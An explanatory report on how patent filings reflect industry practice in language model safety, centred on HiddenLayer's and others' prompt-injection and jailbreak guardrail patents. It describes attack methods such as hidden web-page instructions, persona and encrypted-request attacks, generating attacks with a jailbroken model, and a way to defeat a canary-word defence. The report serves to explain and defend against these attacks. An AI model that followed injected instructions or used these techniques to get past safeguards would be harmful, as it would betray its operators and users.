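# What patent filings reveal about how companies put language model safety into practice

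## How patents work and what they can say about safety practice

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, which a government grants in return for a public description of how the invention works. Companies that build language models, and companies that sell software to protect those models, apply for patents on some of their safety techniques. The filings are dated and often technically detailed, so they may show how the industry puts safety into practice. Their usefulness as a source depends partly on patent law, which governs what a company has to disclose and when outsiders can read it, and partly on why companies file.

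### The techniques in question

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write code or, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. Developers try to keep its behaviour within bounds mainly through alignment methods and guardrails. An alignment method is a training technique meant to make the model itself behave as intended, for instance by rewarding the kind of answer that human reviewers preferred. A guardrail sits outside the model and checks or changes its inputs, outputs or actions. Many guardrails rely on a classifier, a model that sorts an input into categories such as malicious or benign.

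Much of this work responds to two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone who wants instructions for a weapon might ask for them as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection is text, often from a third party, that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. A web page might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the reader's emails, and an assistant summarising the page might follow it.

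### The patent bargain

To get a patent, an applicant must disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to replicate it. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the owner gets exclusive rights in return, generally for 20 years from the filing date. After that, anyone may use the invention.

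A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention, but it does not entitle the owner to do any of those things, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) page *Patents*. A company can hold a valid patent on a guardrail and still not be allowed to sell it, because the product also needs something that a rival has patented. A patent also does not certify quality, since the examiner checks whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious, but does not measure how many attacks it stops.

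The owner of a patent application can enforce nothing until a patent office grants it, and offices reject many applications. GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, lists about 527,000 new US applications and about 365,000 grants in fiscal year 2024. These figures do not give a success rate, because many of the grants went to applications from earlier years. A headline that a company "has patented" a safety technique may be based only on an application.

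A patent also applies only in the country or region that grants it. A company that wants protection in the United States, Europe and China needs a patent in each, so one invention can produce a group of filings, known as a patent family. Analysts therefore usually count families. CSET (2022), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats all the applications and grants in a family as one patent to avoid counting the same invention several times.

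Most of a patent filing is the specification, which explains the invention and its variants. The numbered sentences at the end are the claims, which define what others may not do without permission. To infringe a claim, a product or method must have every feature in it. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a 2024 post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, reproduces a claim on generating and editing text. The claimed method takes in a prompt and a user's instructions, generates text, edits that text when new instructions arrive, and then trains the model further on the basis of the output. A rival product that did everything except the further training would fall outside the wording of that claim, even if it closely resembled the one in the specification. The specification is therefore the better guide to how a safety measure might work, while the claims show what the company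 hopes to own. The claims in an application may be broader than those eventually granted, because applicants often have to narrow them when an examiner objects.

The usual objection concerns prior art, meaning whatever was already public before the filing's priority date. This is the earliest date the filing can rely on when an examiner judges its novelty, normally the date of the first application in the family. Applicants generally have 12 months from then to file in other countries or file a fuller version without losing the date.

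Instead of patenting a technique, a company can keep it as a trade secret. Secrecy has no fixed term, but it gives no protection against a competitor who works out the same technique independently. It is also useful for security products, because an attacker who knows how a filter works may find it easier to get around. A company can also combine patents and secrecy. IPKat points out that a patent on a model need not include the code, and that OpenAI's specifications describe architecture and training only in broad terms. A company could similarly patent the layout of a guardrail and keep secret the training examples and the score at which the classifier blocks a prompt.

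Because of that choice, the absence of a patent is weak evidence that a company lacks a technique. Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, a review of economic research, concludes that fewer than half of inventions get patents. The share varies a good deal with the kind of invention and the size of the firm. In one survey that Clancy describes, US manufacturers reported patenting about half of their new products and less than a third of their new processes. In another, 69 per cent of firms with annual sales above $1 billion rated patents as somewhat or very important, compared with 24 per cent of firms with sales below $10 million. A large company may therefore file more safety patents than a start-up simply because it has a bigger legal department.

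### From a filing to a practice

When a filing does exist, a reader may infer that somebody thought of the technique, that the company paid to protect it, that engineers perhaps built it, and that the company perhaps deployed it in something people use. Each inference deserves less confidence than the one before, and even the first needs some care.

A patent specification can describe much more than the company has built. An applicant cannot add new technical matter after filing, so a careful drafter includes every variant that a later claim might need. A specification for a prompt filter might cover classifiers that use a neural network, a decision tree or a list of banned phrases, and systems that block a suspicious prompt, rewrite it, log it or pass it to a human. The engineers may have built one of these versions or none, since patent law requires a sufficient description but not a working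 prototype. Passages that begin "in some embodiments" describe possibilities, and a reader who treats each one as a feature of the company's product will think it has far more defences than it does.

Paying patent fees shows that a company expected some benefit, though not necessarily from using the invention. Some filings are defensive. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* on generative AI describes large technology companies as building portfolios to protect future revenues against other owners' demands for licence fees, since a company with its own patents can offer to trade licences. Other filings are meant partly to impress investors and partners, who may see a portfolio as a sign of expertise, according to WIPO's general guidance for businesses. This can help a company raise money. That motive could matter a great deal to a young company selling guardrails, because its customers and backers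 have few other ways to judge its technology.

For *Used, blocking and sleeping patents*, Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016) surveyed inventors in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States, and received more than 22,000 usable answers about European applications with priority dates from 2003 to 2005. They counted a patent as used if it had gone into a product or an internal process, or if its owner had licensed it, sold it or founded a company on it. By this broad definition, owners used 62 per cent of the granted patents, 59 per cent of the applications still pending and half of those withdrawn or rejected. Inventors also rated reasons for filing from 1 to 5. Blocking competitors averaged 3.83 and pure defence 3.39, while reputation scored lower. Some of the unused patents served to block rivals, while others, which the researchers call sleeping patents, served no purpose that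 the inventor could name.

Fewer patents count as used if use means leading to a new product. *Patents to Products* (Moreira, Argente and Hanley, 2023) studied consumer goods and estimated that 62 per cent of patents lead to no new product. The survey's figure of 62 per cent for patents in use is higher because it has a broader definition, which would include a patent on a factory process or one that earns licence fees, even though such patents might never lead to a new product. A working paper from the same project, *Patents to Products* by Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, adds that products do follow filings on average, but that the link weakens as firms grow. This is a problem for studying AI safety because some of the companies of most interest are among the largest in the world.

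Large firms can also understand an invention and decide not to use it. Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization*, describe how Kodak's engineers filed a patent on a digital camera in 1977, but the company kept the invention out of its products because it feared hurting film sales. A company could likewise patent a safety filter and then leave it unused because it annoys customers or slows down replies.

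None of these studies looked at language model safety, and the survey's inventors answered at least four years after the priority date, which is longer than many guardrail filings have existed. Still, as a starting estimate, the studies suggest perhaps about even odds that a company uses a given safety patent in some form. The odds that the defence runs by default for ordinary users must be lower. Product documentation, a technical report or an engineer's public account can change these estimates substantially. Harford and colleagues use similar evidence on a large scale, comparing the text of each company's patents with descriptions of its new products and treating an unusually close match as a sign of use.

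### When a filing becomes visible

Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after its priority date, so one first filed in June 2025 normally comes out in December 2026. At the start of December 2026, an outsider can read most of what companies first filed by the start of June 2025, but very little of what they have filed since.

The 18-month delay before publication runs from the first filing in the family, so a later application can be published soon after it is filed. If a company files a provisional application (a short US placeholder that the patent office does not itself publish) in June 2025 and a full application in June 2026, the full text appears in December 2026, only six months after it was filed. IPWatchdog's *The Myth of the 18-Month Delay in Publishing Patent Applications* (2015) found that 55 per cent of the US applications in one month's batch were published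 within a year of their own filing dates. As readers of the article pointed out, though, many of the quickest were follow-up applications that reuse the text of an older one, so the ideas in them were mostly public already.

The delay also distorts charts of patent filings. In CSET's count, filings by many of the leading AI patenters appeared to fall in 2019, which CSET attributed to possible lags in the data. Any chart of safety patents by filing year will show a similar drop over its last year and a half, even if companies are not filing less.

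A patent becomes public when it is granted, so a filing that is examined quickly can become public before the application would normally be published. IPKat reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had obtained some of its patents nine or ten months after filing. US applicants can pay for faster examination through Track One, in which the USPTO aims to reach a final decision within about 12 months. According to the Federal Register (2025), the office received more than 15,000 such requests in fiscal year 2024, or roughly 3 per cent of the year's applications. It has since raised the annual limit to 20,000. Applicants who don't need a fast grant can still request early publication, which takes the USPTO about 14 weeks.

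Other applications become public late or never. An applicant in the United States can ask the office not to publish, under conditions set out in the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*. The applicant must make the request when filing the application and certify that it has not filed and will not file for the same invention in any country, or under any treaty, that requires publication at 18 months. A company that also wants protection in Europe cannot certify this. An applicant that later decides to file abroad must withdraw the request before doing so or notify the office within 45 days afterwards. If the request stands, the application stays secret until the office grants a patent, and if it never does, the public may never learn that the application existed.

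Google, now one of the main model developers, once relied heavily on this option. C-IP2's *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, by researchers at George Mason University's law school, examined 100 randomly chosen patents from each of the ten companies that received the most US patents in 2014. Google had asked for secrecy in 80 of its 100 cases, Qualcomm in one, and the other eight companies in none. The figures are old and Google may have changed its policy, but they show how far a count of published applications can understate a single firm's work.

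A company that publishes a research paper may or may not later patent the work. In many countries an inventor's own paper counts as prior art against a later application, although some allow a grace period of six to 12 months, and the United States allows one year. The USPTO's *Use of Affidavits or Declarations Under 37 CFR 1.130* gives an example in which an inventor, Maria, presents an invention at a virtual conference on June 7, 2020. Another researcher publishes the same thing in a journal on March 16, 2021, and Maria's company applies for a patent on May 18, 2021. The examiner rejects the claims because the article predates the application, but must withdraw the rejection once Maria proves the date and content of her talk. If the company had applied in mid-June 2021, more than a year after the talk, the talk itself would have counted against the application.

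For a company that files only in the United States, the grace period adds to the publication delay. If its researchers post a paper on a new guardrail in March 2026, the company can wait until March 2027 to apply for a patent, and the patent office might not publish the application until September 2028. For about two and a half years, then, nobody outside the company can be sure that others will remain free to use the technique.

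## What counts of filings show, and why they gather around guardrail products

Several organisations count AI patents, and their totals are rising quickly. But none of the large counts has a safety category, so they cannot show how many patents cover guardrails or alignment methods. The most detailed figures on safety patents come from HiddenLayer, a start-up that sells protection for AI models.

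### The large counts

WIPO's 2024 report on generative AI counted 733 patent families published in 2014 and more than 14,000 in 2023. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counted 18,862 for 2024 and 37,808 for 2025. Families on large language models grew even faster, from 881 in 2023 to more than 14,100 in 2025.

To find these families, WIPO's analysts first searched broadly, using keywords and patent classes (the codes that patent offices use to sort inventions by subject) and running almost 100 short descriptions, such as generative AI "for chatbots", through an AI search tool. They then trained a language model called BERT to discard filings that were not about generative AI. In a sample test, 80 per cent of the filings that BERT kept belonged in the count, and it kept 90 per cent of those it should have. The 2026 update uses the same method. If the error rate also stayed the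 same, about 7,500 of the families counted for 2025 are not about generative AI. That makes little difference to the overall trend, but errors on this scale could badly distort the count for a small category such as guardrails.

WIPO sorted the families by type of model and type of data, and in its 2024 report also by 21 areas of application, such as education, transport and security. Safety is not one of these areas, and the descriptions that the analysts fed to the search tool do not mention safety, alignment, jailbreaks or prompt injection. The closest terms they contain are "cybersecurity", "regulatory compliance", "fact-checking" and "AI understanding".

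IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data, publishes a yearly count of AI patents. Its July press release, *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), reports that patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83 per cent more than three years earlier. The full report, *Inventing AI* (2026), also counts 209,518 applications. It gives separate shares for generative AI and for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, but gives no share for safety.

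IFI CLAIMS's full report says agents made up 9 per cent of AI patent applications worldwide, up from 5 per cent, and 15 per cent of those in the United States, up from 7. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reported the US figures as global ones, probably because the press release doesn't say that the 15 per cent is a US figure. The previous edition, IFI CLAIMS's *Tracking the evolution of AI with patents*, also gives 5 per cent for the world and 7 per cent for the United States. Because these are shares of applications, multiplying them by the 107,279 grants would not give the number of agent patents.

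WIPO and IFI CLAIMS disagree about the total amount of AI patenting. WIPO counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, about twice IFI CLAIMS's number of applications, even though WIPO's data come partly from IFI CLAIMS's database. Since one family can contain several applications, WIPO's figure should be lower. The gap probably comes mostly from different definitions of AI. As a result, generative AI makes up 8.7 per cent of AI patenting in WIPO's figures and 23 per cent in IFI CLAIMS's. The counts are closer for language models, which have a more distinctive name. *Large Language Models Patent Landscape 2026* (2026), from Patsnap, another seller of patent data, finds 19,964 families, while WIPO finds about 20,900 for 2014 to 2025. "AI safety" is a much vaguer term than "large language model", so a count of safety patents would depend heavily on who defined it.

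Researchers who want to count filings themselves can start with a US government dataset. USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers* classifies 13.2 million patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023 by eight component technologies of AI, such as machine learning and speech, but again not by safety.

These counts have no safety category, so they cannot show what share of AI patents concerns safety, which company holds the most safety patents, or whether patents on guardrails outnumber those on alignment methods. Filings on generative AI doubled in 2025, but filings on safety may have grown faster or hardly at all.

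Two older sets of figures come closer to the subject, but they disagree widely. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) found only 28 relevant patents. Thirteen concerned explainability, 11 fairness, four (14 per cent) privacy and two security, with some patents under more than one heading. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) repeats figures from a Chinese research institute, in which privacy accounted for 63 per cent of patents as of April 2022, explainability for 10 per cent and fairness for 6 per cent. The paper describes these as shares of all AI patents, which is hardly credible, so the institute was probably counting only patents on trustworthy AI. Both sets predate nearly all the guardrail filings.

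### How a search for safety patents goes wrong

An analyst who tried to fill the gap by searching a patent database for safety terms would probably find too many irrelevant patents and miss many relevant ones.

WIPO's "security" area is an example of over-counting. It includes a generative AI filing if the title, abstract or claims contain a word such as "security", "surveillance" or "biometrics", or if the filing carries certain class codes, such as G06F 21, which covers protecting computers and data against unauthorised activity. WIPO found 2,226 patent families in this area for 2014 to 2023, of which only 46 involved large language models. Its example is an IBM patent that uses generative AI to give a transmitter an identifiable signature. This secures something other than the AI, whereas a guardrail protects the AI system or the people using it. IFI CLAIMS mentions a similar case, a Microsoft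 patent from April 2026 that uses agents to decide whether data is malicious. A search for "agent" and "malicious" would return it along with patents on protecting agents from attackers.

Other safety terms have the same problem. Researchers call an attack on a model "adversarial", but the word also appears in "generative adversarial networks", an older type of image generator that trains two neural networks against each other. WIPO counts about 18,800 patent families on those networks. A search for "safety" would also return patents on self-driving cars, "alignment" would return patents on image processing, and "guardrail" would return patents on road barriers.

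HiddenLayer's patents illustrate the opposite error. Trea's *HiddenLayer, Inc*, a page on a patent-listing site, lists 18 patents that the company had received by March 2025. Only four have "prompt injection" in the title. A title search for that phrase would miss "Generative AI model protection using sidecars", for instance. A full-text search would catch more, but it would also include filings that mention prompt injection once in a long list of possible uses.

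Patent classes are of limited help. Seventeen of the 18 patents on Trea's list are in G06, which covers computing in general. Narrower classes exist, but patent offices create them only after a subject has become popular, as WIPO acknowledges. The vocabulary also takes time to settle. The term "prompt injection" came into use in 2022, so an earlier filing on the same problem would have used another term.

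Patents on alignment methods are probably harder to find than patents on guardrails. A company that trains its model on human ratings can describe the invention as a way to get better answers and never mention safety, so the filing would look like any other machine learning patent. WIPO's 2024 report put about 28,900 patent families under "software/other applications", many because the title, abstract and claims did not point to a specific use. Some of these may well be safety patents.

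A credible count would need people to read a sample of the filings and report how many the search had wrongly included or missed. It would also have to separate patents on protecting AI models from patents on using AI to protect something else.

### HiddenLayer's portfolio

HiddenLayer, which is based in Austin, Texas, has sorted its own patents. Pearcy (2025), in *Securing AI Through Patented Innovation*, a post on the company's website, reported 25 granted patents and put them into four groups:

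| Group | Patents | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Language model protection | 14 | Prompt injection, data leaks and exposure of personal information |
| Model integrity | 5 | Tracing where a model came from and finding hidden backdoors |
| Runtime monitoring | 2 | Detecting and disrupting attacks as they happen |
| Encryption | 4 | Encrypting data with machine learning, including hidden compartments |

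Pearcy also listed 31 international filings and 56 "pending and planned" US applications. The 56 overstates what HiddenLayer had submitted, because planned applications have not yet been filed. The portfolio has since grown, and in September 2026 HiddenLayer (2026) announced that its researchers held 39 granted patents and had 65 pending.

Pearcy describes the portfolio as the foundation of three product lines. AIDR protects models while they are in use, Model Scanner checks models for tampering, and Automated Red Teaming attacks a customer's AI systems to find their weaknesses. Of the 25 patents, 21 fit the first two products. Those on language model protection and runtime monitoring fit AIDR, and those on model integrity fit Model Scanner. The encryption patents don't clearly fit any of the three, and none of the four groups of patents corresponds to red teaming.

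This fit is closer than the surveys of patents in general would suggest, which put the odds that an owner uses a given patent at about even. But the match is only in broad topics, and AIDR could protect against prompt injection without using the specific method in any of the 14 patents. Pearcy goes further and tells customers that the patents represent "tested, defensible innovations", but a granted patent is not evidence that the invention was tested.

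HiddenLayer's grants also show how one company's patents can look like an industry trend. On Trea's list, the start-up received one patent in 2023 and 12 in 2024. A chart of AI model security patents based on this list would show a twelvefold increase in a year.

HiddenLayer built this portfolio deliberately. Jones Day's *HiddenLayer develops patent portfolio for protecting machine learning models from malicious activities* (2023) describes the law firm's work in developing it. A few people produced much of the portfolio. The pages *Kenneth Yeung* and *Tanner Burns* on Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks US inventors, list at least 11 HiddenLayer patents for each man by the end of 2025. Yeung and Burns share eight of these patents with a third inventor, Kwesi Cappel.

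Some of the patents probably cover much the same invention. Three titles appear twice among the 18 patents on Trea's list. HiddenLayer, for example, received a patent on protecting a model with an "output blocklist" in May 2024 and another with the same title in November 2025. Repeated titles usually come from follow-up applications that claim a different version of the same invention. Counting patent families removes most of this duplication, but not the overlap between separate filings on related ideas, such as the two patents HiddenLayer received within a week in April 2025 on attacks disguised with unusual Unicode characters.

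A single company can also distort counts in the tens of thousands. WIPO found that the Japanese company SoftBank had become the largest owner of generative AI patents, with 2,985 families, almost all of them published in 2025. Japan's total rose from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, overtaking South Korea's. Without SoftBank, Japan's 2025 total would have been around 850. SoftBank also accounts for nearly a sixth of the worldwide increase between 2024 and 2025. A chart of safety patents should therefore show the trend with and without its largest filer.

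### The larger companies

Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Google and IBM do not appear to publish a similar breakdown of their safety patents. WIPO counts 1,083 generative AI patent families of all kinds for Google's parent company Alphabet, 865 for Microsoft and 821 for IBM. If 5 per cent of Alphabet's families concerned guardrails, it would have 54 of them, more than HiddenLayer's 39 granted patents. HiddenLayer may therefore be the most visible owner of guardrail patents without being the largest.

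Individual filings confirm that Cisco is active in the area, but not how active. The Prosecution Insights page *Early Detection of Prompt Injection Attacks Using Semantic Analysis* (2026) tracks a US application that Cisco filed in December 2023 and that was in its third round of examination in April 2026. A second page, *Task Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence Based on Prompt Processing Units* (2026), tracks another Cisco application, from October 2024.

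Chinese companies are harder still to assess. Tencent, the insurer Ping An and Baidu are among the largest owners of generative AI patents, and inventors in China produced more than 43,000 patent families in 2024 and 2025. WIPO does not say how many of these concern safety. Chinese applicants file mostly at home, so a search of US patents would miss most of their work, and a worldwide count might consist largely of Chinese filings.

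Acquisitions make ownership harder to follow. Cisco bought the AI security start-up Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought another, Protect AI, in 2025. The buyer of a whole company normally gets its patents too, but it is unclear how many safety patents changed hands in these deals or how much the buyers valued them. Owners do not always publish changes of ownership, according to WIPO, whose analysts assigned each patent to its most probable owner. When a database updates its records after a takeover, the buyer's patent count may jump even though its own engineers invented nothing new. Without the update, the start-up stays listed as an independent filer.

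### Why guardrails might attract patents

The evidence that filings cluster around guardrail products is thin, since it consists mainly of HiddenLayer's portfolio and individual filings by other companies. Some of the apparent clustering may also arise because guardrail patents are easier to find. Still, there are several reasons to expect companies to patent guardrails more often.

A guardrail can be sold as a separate product because it sits outside the model. A security company can sell one to a bank that uses someone else's model, and a patent may stop rivals from selling the same thing. An alignment method is useful mainly to companies that train models, and they benefit from it through the model they sell. HiddenLayer's patents fit this explanation well, since most of them match something the company sells. OpenAI's small portfolio also fits, since WIPO describes it as mostly covering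 product features rather than the underlying models. Research on other industries also found that manufacturers patent a larger share of their new products than of their new processes.

Rivals' use of a guardrail may also be easier to detect than their use of a training method, and a patent is worth little if its owner cannot tell when someone is infringing it. A company can buy a competitor's filter and send it thousands of prompts to see which ones it blocks, but it cannot watch the competitor train a model. Some guardrails are still hard to inspect from outside. An outsider might be able to infer that a product checks answers against a list of banned outputs, but it would be much harder to establish that it uses the method in HiddenLayer's "Prompt injection classifier using intermediate results", which depends on signals from inside the model. Companies also have a reason to patent filters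 that outsiders can study, because competitors may be able to copy them, and secrecy would then offer little protection.

Start-ups may want patents to show to investors and possible buyers. HiddenLayer clearly thinks they help. Pearcy wrote that the patents send a signal "to customers and partners", and the company listed its patent numbers in the September 2026 announcement that it had raised $100 million. But the announcement gives more prominence to a more than tenfold rise in annual recurring revenue and more than 50 new customers, and none of the three investors it quotes mentions patents. IFI CLAIMS advises investors to study a company's patents before investing, but it sells patent data and so has an interest in giving that advice. There is good evidence that HiddenLayer uses its patents to promote itself, but only weak evidence that investors paid more because of them.

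Security companies also have a long habit of patenting. PatentWorld's *Defending digital infrastructure through innovation* credits IBM with 14,174 cybersecurity patents and Intel with 4,512, followed by Microsoft and Cisco. These totals include subjects such as encryption and network security, so they are weak evidence about AI. Email filtering is a closer parallel, because it also sorts incoming text into harmless and dangerous. IFI CLAIMS's *Technology Spotlight* describes email security patents from two specialist firms, KnowBe4 and Darktrace. A company whose lawyers have patented email filters can easily ask them to do the same for prompt filters. Habit does not explain HiddenLayer, though, a young company that had to hire a law firm to build its portfolio.

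US patent law may add to the difference. It excludes abstract ideas, and *Global AI Patent Surge*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes examiners as applying this rule inconsistently to AI inventions. The applicant for a guardrail patent can argue that the invention protects a computer system from attack, which is a concrete technical benefit, while a new training method may look more like mathematics. If this difference affects examiners' decisions, a comparison of those decisions should show that they reject alignment methods as abstract more often than guardrails.

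HiddenLayer's record best supports the explanation that companies patent what they can sell separately. It cannot show whether the same is true of Microsoft or Google, which sell both models and the guardrails around them.

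## Which defences the patents describe

The large counts have no category for safety, so learning which defences companies patent requires reading some of the filings. The ten discussed here are a hand-picked sample, so they show which designs some companies have tried to protect but not how common each design is. Three are patents granted to HiddenLayer. Cisco filed two applications, and the software companies Intuit and Micro Focus filed one each. The other three are applications that US examiners have cited as prior art against Intuit or Micro Focus. All ten describe guardrails, so they offer no evidence about alignment methods.

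### HiddenLayer's prompt filter

HiddenLayer's *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier* (US patent 12,248,883) describes a complete system for checking prompts. HiddenLayer applied for the patent in March 2024 and received it in March 2025.

The system starts with a proxy, a program that relays traffic between users' devices and the model. The proxy intercepts each prompt before it reaches the model and sends an analysis engine either the whole prompt or only extracts or measurements taken from it.

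The analysis engine then converts the prompt into vectors, which are long lists of numbers representing the text, and condenses them into shorter lists called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the system may recognise two attacks with the same aim even if they share few words, which a list of banned phrases could not do.

Next, a classifier uses the embeddings to detect whether the prompt is malicious. The patent broadly defines a malicious prompt as one that makes the model respond in an undesired way. The classifier is trained on examples labelled malicious or benign. HiddenLayer lists several possible kinds of model, from logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted evidence, to a language model called XLNet. In the basic version, the classifier gives a score, near 1 for malicious and near 0 for benign. A more elaborate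 version also identifies the type of attack. The patent lists seven types, including giving the model a persona unrelated to its purpose, scattering unusual characters through a request, spreading a request over several messages, and encrypting a request and asking the model to decrypt it.

Finally, the system acts on the result. It passes a benign prompt to the model. It can block a malicious one, flag it for review, or remove the harmful part and let the model answer the rest. It can also end the session, block the sender's network address, or rewrite whatever that sender submits next. The advantage of rewriting is that attackers still get an answer, so they may not realise the system has caught them.

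HiddenLayer describes ten ways of arranging these parts. In some, a classifier that needs little compute runs next to the model, screens every prompt and passes only the doubtful ones to a more compute-intensive classifier on remote servers. In another, everything runs alongside the model and no prompt goes to an outside service. The system can also check the model's outputs before the user sees them.

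### What the patent covers

Claim 1, the broadest statement of what HiddenLayer owns, is much narrower than this description. It requires an analysis engine that is "remote from the model environment" and uses "an ensemble of machine learning-based prompt injection classifiers". At least two of these classifiers must look for different types of attack. When they find one, the system must keep the prompt from reaching the model and respond according to the type of attack.

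A competitor could therefore copy much of the specification without infringing the wording of claim 1. The claim would not cover a product that uses a single classifier to block every prompt above a certain score, because it requires a second classifier. Nor would it cover a product that only logs suspicious prompts, because it requires keeping them from the model. Three of HiddenLayer's ten arrangements fall outside the claim because they have no remote analysis engine, which the patent's other two independent claims (those that don't build on another claim) also require. A bank that refuses to send customers' messages to outside servers would probably choose one of those three. Leaving out embeddings would not be enough to avoid claim 1, because they appear only in narrower claims.

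The requirement that the response depend on the type of attack is also the part the specification explains least. HiddenLayer lists types of attack and possible responses but never says which response goes with which attack. The system might treat an encrypted request differently from a misleading persona, for example, but the specification doesn't explain how or why that would help.

The general layout is in commercial use. Anthropic lets organisations that use its Claude models send each prompt to an outside security service before the model processes it. Cisco says its AI Defense product can act as that service, inspecting the prompt and returning a verdict of allow or deny. The product resembles the checkpoint in HiddenLayer's specification, but the verdict does not show whether Cisco uses separate classifiers for different attacks.

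### Training a filter on attack templates

A classifier needs many examples of attacks, and real ones are scarce. Yeung, Burns and Cappel (2026) describe a way to generate more in *GenAI prompt injection classifier training using prompt attack structures*, a HiddenLayer patent (US 12,657,297). They observe that many attacks reuse the same framework with a different harmful request inside, so they turn each framework into a template with some slots for harmless text and others for harmful text. A language model then fills the slots. With 1,000 pieces of text for each slot, 50 templates that each had one harmless and one harmful slot could produce 50 million different prompts.

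Most commercial models refuse to write the harmful text needed to train the filter, so Yeung and colleagues propose using a jailbroken model, one trained to produce harmful text, or one never trained to refuse. A second model with its guardrails intact can write the harmless text. When a new kind of attack appears, a researcher or a language model can turn it into a template, generate variations and retrain the filter.

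Training a filter on prompts built from templates could help a security company respond quickly to a new attack, but the filter might learn to recognise the templates themselves. A million prompts built on 50 templates contain only 50 frameworks, and an attacker who invents another may get past the filter until the company collects an example.

Claim 1 of this patent covers a filter trained on such data, wherever it runs and whatever it does with a malicious prompt. The claim is therefore broader in some respects than claim 1 of the earlier patent, although it requires a particular kind of training data. Another claim covers producing the data, even if nobody trains a filter on it. Whether a competitor infringes these claims depends on how it trained its filter, so the patent does not fit the idea that companies prefer to patent what they can detect in a rival's product.

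### Reading the model's internal signals

The third HiddenLayer patent, US 12,549,598, describes a defence that monitors the inside of the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes numbers called activations to the next. Kawasaki and Davis (2026), in *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis*, propose capturing these numbers partway through and giving them to a classifier, because an attack might produce a recognisable pattern in the activations even when its wording looks innocent.

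The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a security company does not normally have when its customer rents a model over the internet. It would suit the model's developer, or a company running a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Kawasaki and Davis also describe a workaround, in which a second model imitates the first and the classifier takes the second model's activations as input. The second model can be a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely to run faster.

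The patent's claims are limited to multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text. An encoder converts the input into a form that the model's layers can process, and the system then captures the activations. This might help against an instruction hidden in a picture, which a text-only filter would miss.

The three patents make different claims, but long passages of their specifications are identical, including the ten arrangements, the seven types of attack and most of the possible responses. Drafters routinely copy text from one application to the next, so finding network address blocking in all three patents is barely stronger evidence that HiddenLayer uses it than finding it in one.

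### Checking answers, outside data and the surrounding software

Cisco's two applications differ from HiddenLayer's patents in what they examine. According to Prosecution Insights, the method in the December 2023 application compares the vectors of words in a prompt to see how much its topics vary. They would vary a lot in a prompt that begins with a question about holiday bookings and moves on to the system's passwords. However, some ordinary prompts also change subject, and an attack can stay on one subject. Prosecution Insights describes the other application, from October 2024, as covering a system that checks whether a response may go back to the user, given the task and its context.

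The system in Intuit's application also checks the model's answer. Prosecution Insights' *Prompt Injection Attack Detection in Responses from Large Language Models* reproduces an examiner's account of it. The system compares the response with a schema, a fixed structure of labelled values, and reports an attack if the response does not fit. For instance, an accounting program might use a model to extract the date and amount of an invoice. If the model returns a paragraph of text instead, the system can report an attack without recognising the specific method used. It would miss an attack that changed the amount but kept the format, and it would be of little use for a chatbot, whose answers have no fixed structure.

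The same examiner cites an application by Clement and colleagues in which the system adds a secret to the prompt along with the user's text. The secret is a random sequence of ordinary words that the model should include in its response. If the words are missing, the system treats this as a sign that an attack has diverted the model from its instructions and returns an error message. The inventors chose ordinary words because a model can repeat them more easily than random characters. The system can change the secret after a set number of messages. An attacker who knew about the scheme might tell the model to keep including the secret words while ignoring its other instructions.

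Prosecution Insights' *Reviewing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Prompts and Outputs to Identify Malicious Behavior* reproduces an examiner's rejection of Micro Focus's claims that cites two more applications. One, by Hen, covers software that collects outside data and acts on it automatically. In its example, a prompt injection on a website makes the software send data from a database to an attacker. Hen's system classifies any prompt containing outside data before it reaches the model, and blocks the prompt if the classifier's confidence that it is malicious exceeds a set threshold.

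The other, by Jones, keeps a database of prompts that have already passed its checks. A new prompt that matches one of them can skip further checks, unless the security models have changed since. Jones's system also finds and removes restricted data, and can block a response that contains banned terms. When it blocks a request, it can tell the user why, which helps an innocent user rephrase the question but may also help an attacker. HiddenLayer's idea is instead to rewrite the prompt without telling the user.

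Micro Focus's patent application describes the most extensive response to suspicious activity. Its system monitors prompts and outputs, and can quarantine or unload the software involved, stop part of a running program, or remove malicious code. It can also act when prompts come from a new source or outputs go to a new destination.

| Owner or inventor | Date | What the system inspects | What happens on detection |
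|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 12,248,883 | Granted March 2025 | Prompt, using classifiers for different attacks | Keeps the prompt from the model, with a response that depends on the attack |
| HiddenLayer, 12,549,598 | Granted February 2026 | Activations inside the model or a copy | Blocks, flags or rewrites the prompt, or blocks the sender |
| HiddenLayer, 12,657,297 | Granted June 2026 | Prompt, using a classifier trained on filled-in templates | Reports the result to other software, which can block, flag or rewrite |
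| Cisco, semantic analysis | Filed December 2023 | Variation among the topics in a prompt | Classifies the prompt as malicious |
| Cisco, task control | Filed October 2024 | Response, given the task and context | Decides whether the response may go back to the user |
| Intuit | Filed April 2024 | Structure of the response | Signals a prompt injection attack |
| Micro Focus | Filed July 2024 | Prompts, outputs, and where they come from and go | Quarantines or stops the affected software |
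| Clement and colleagues | Published November 2024 | Whether the response contains a secret | Returns an error message |
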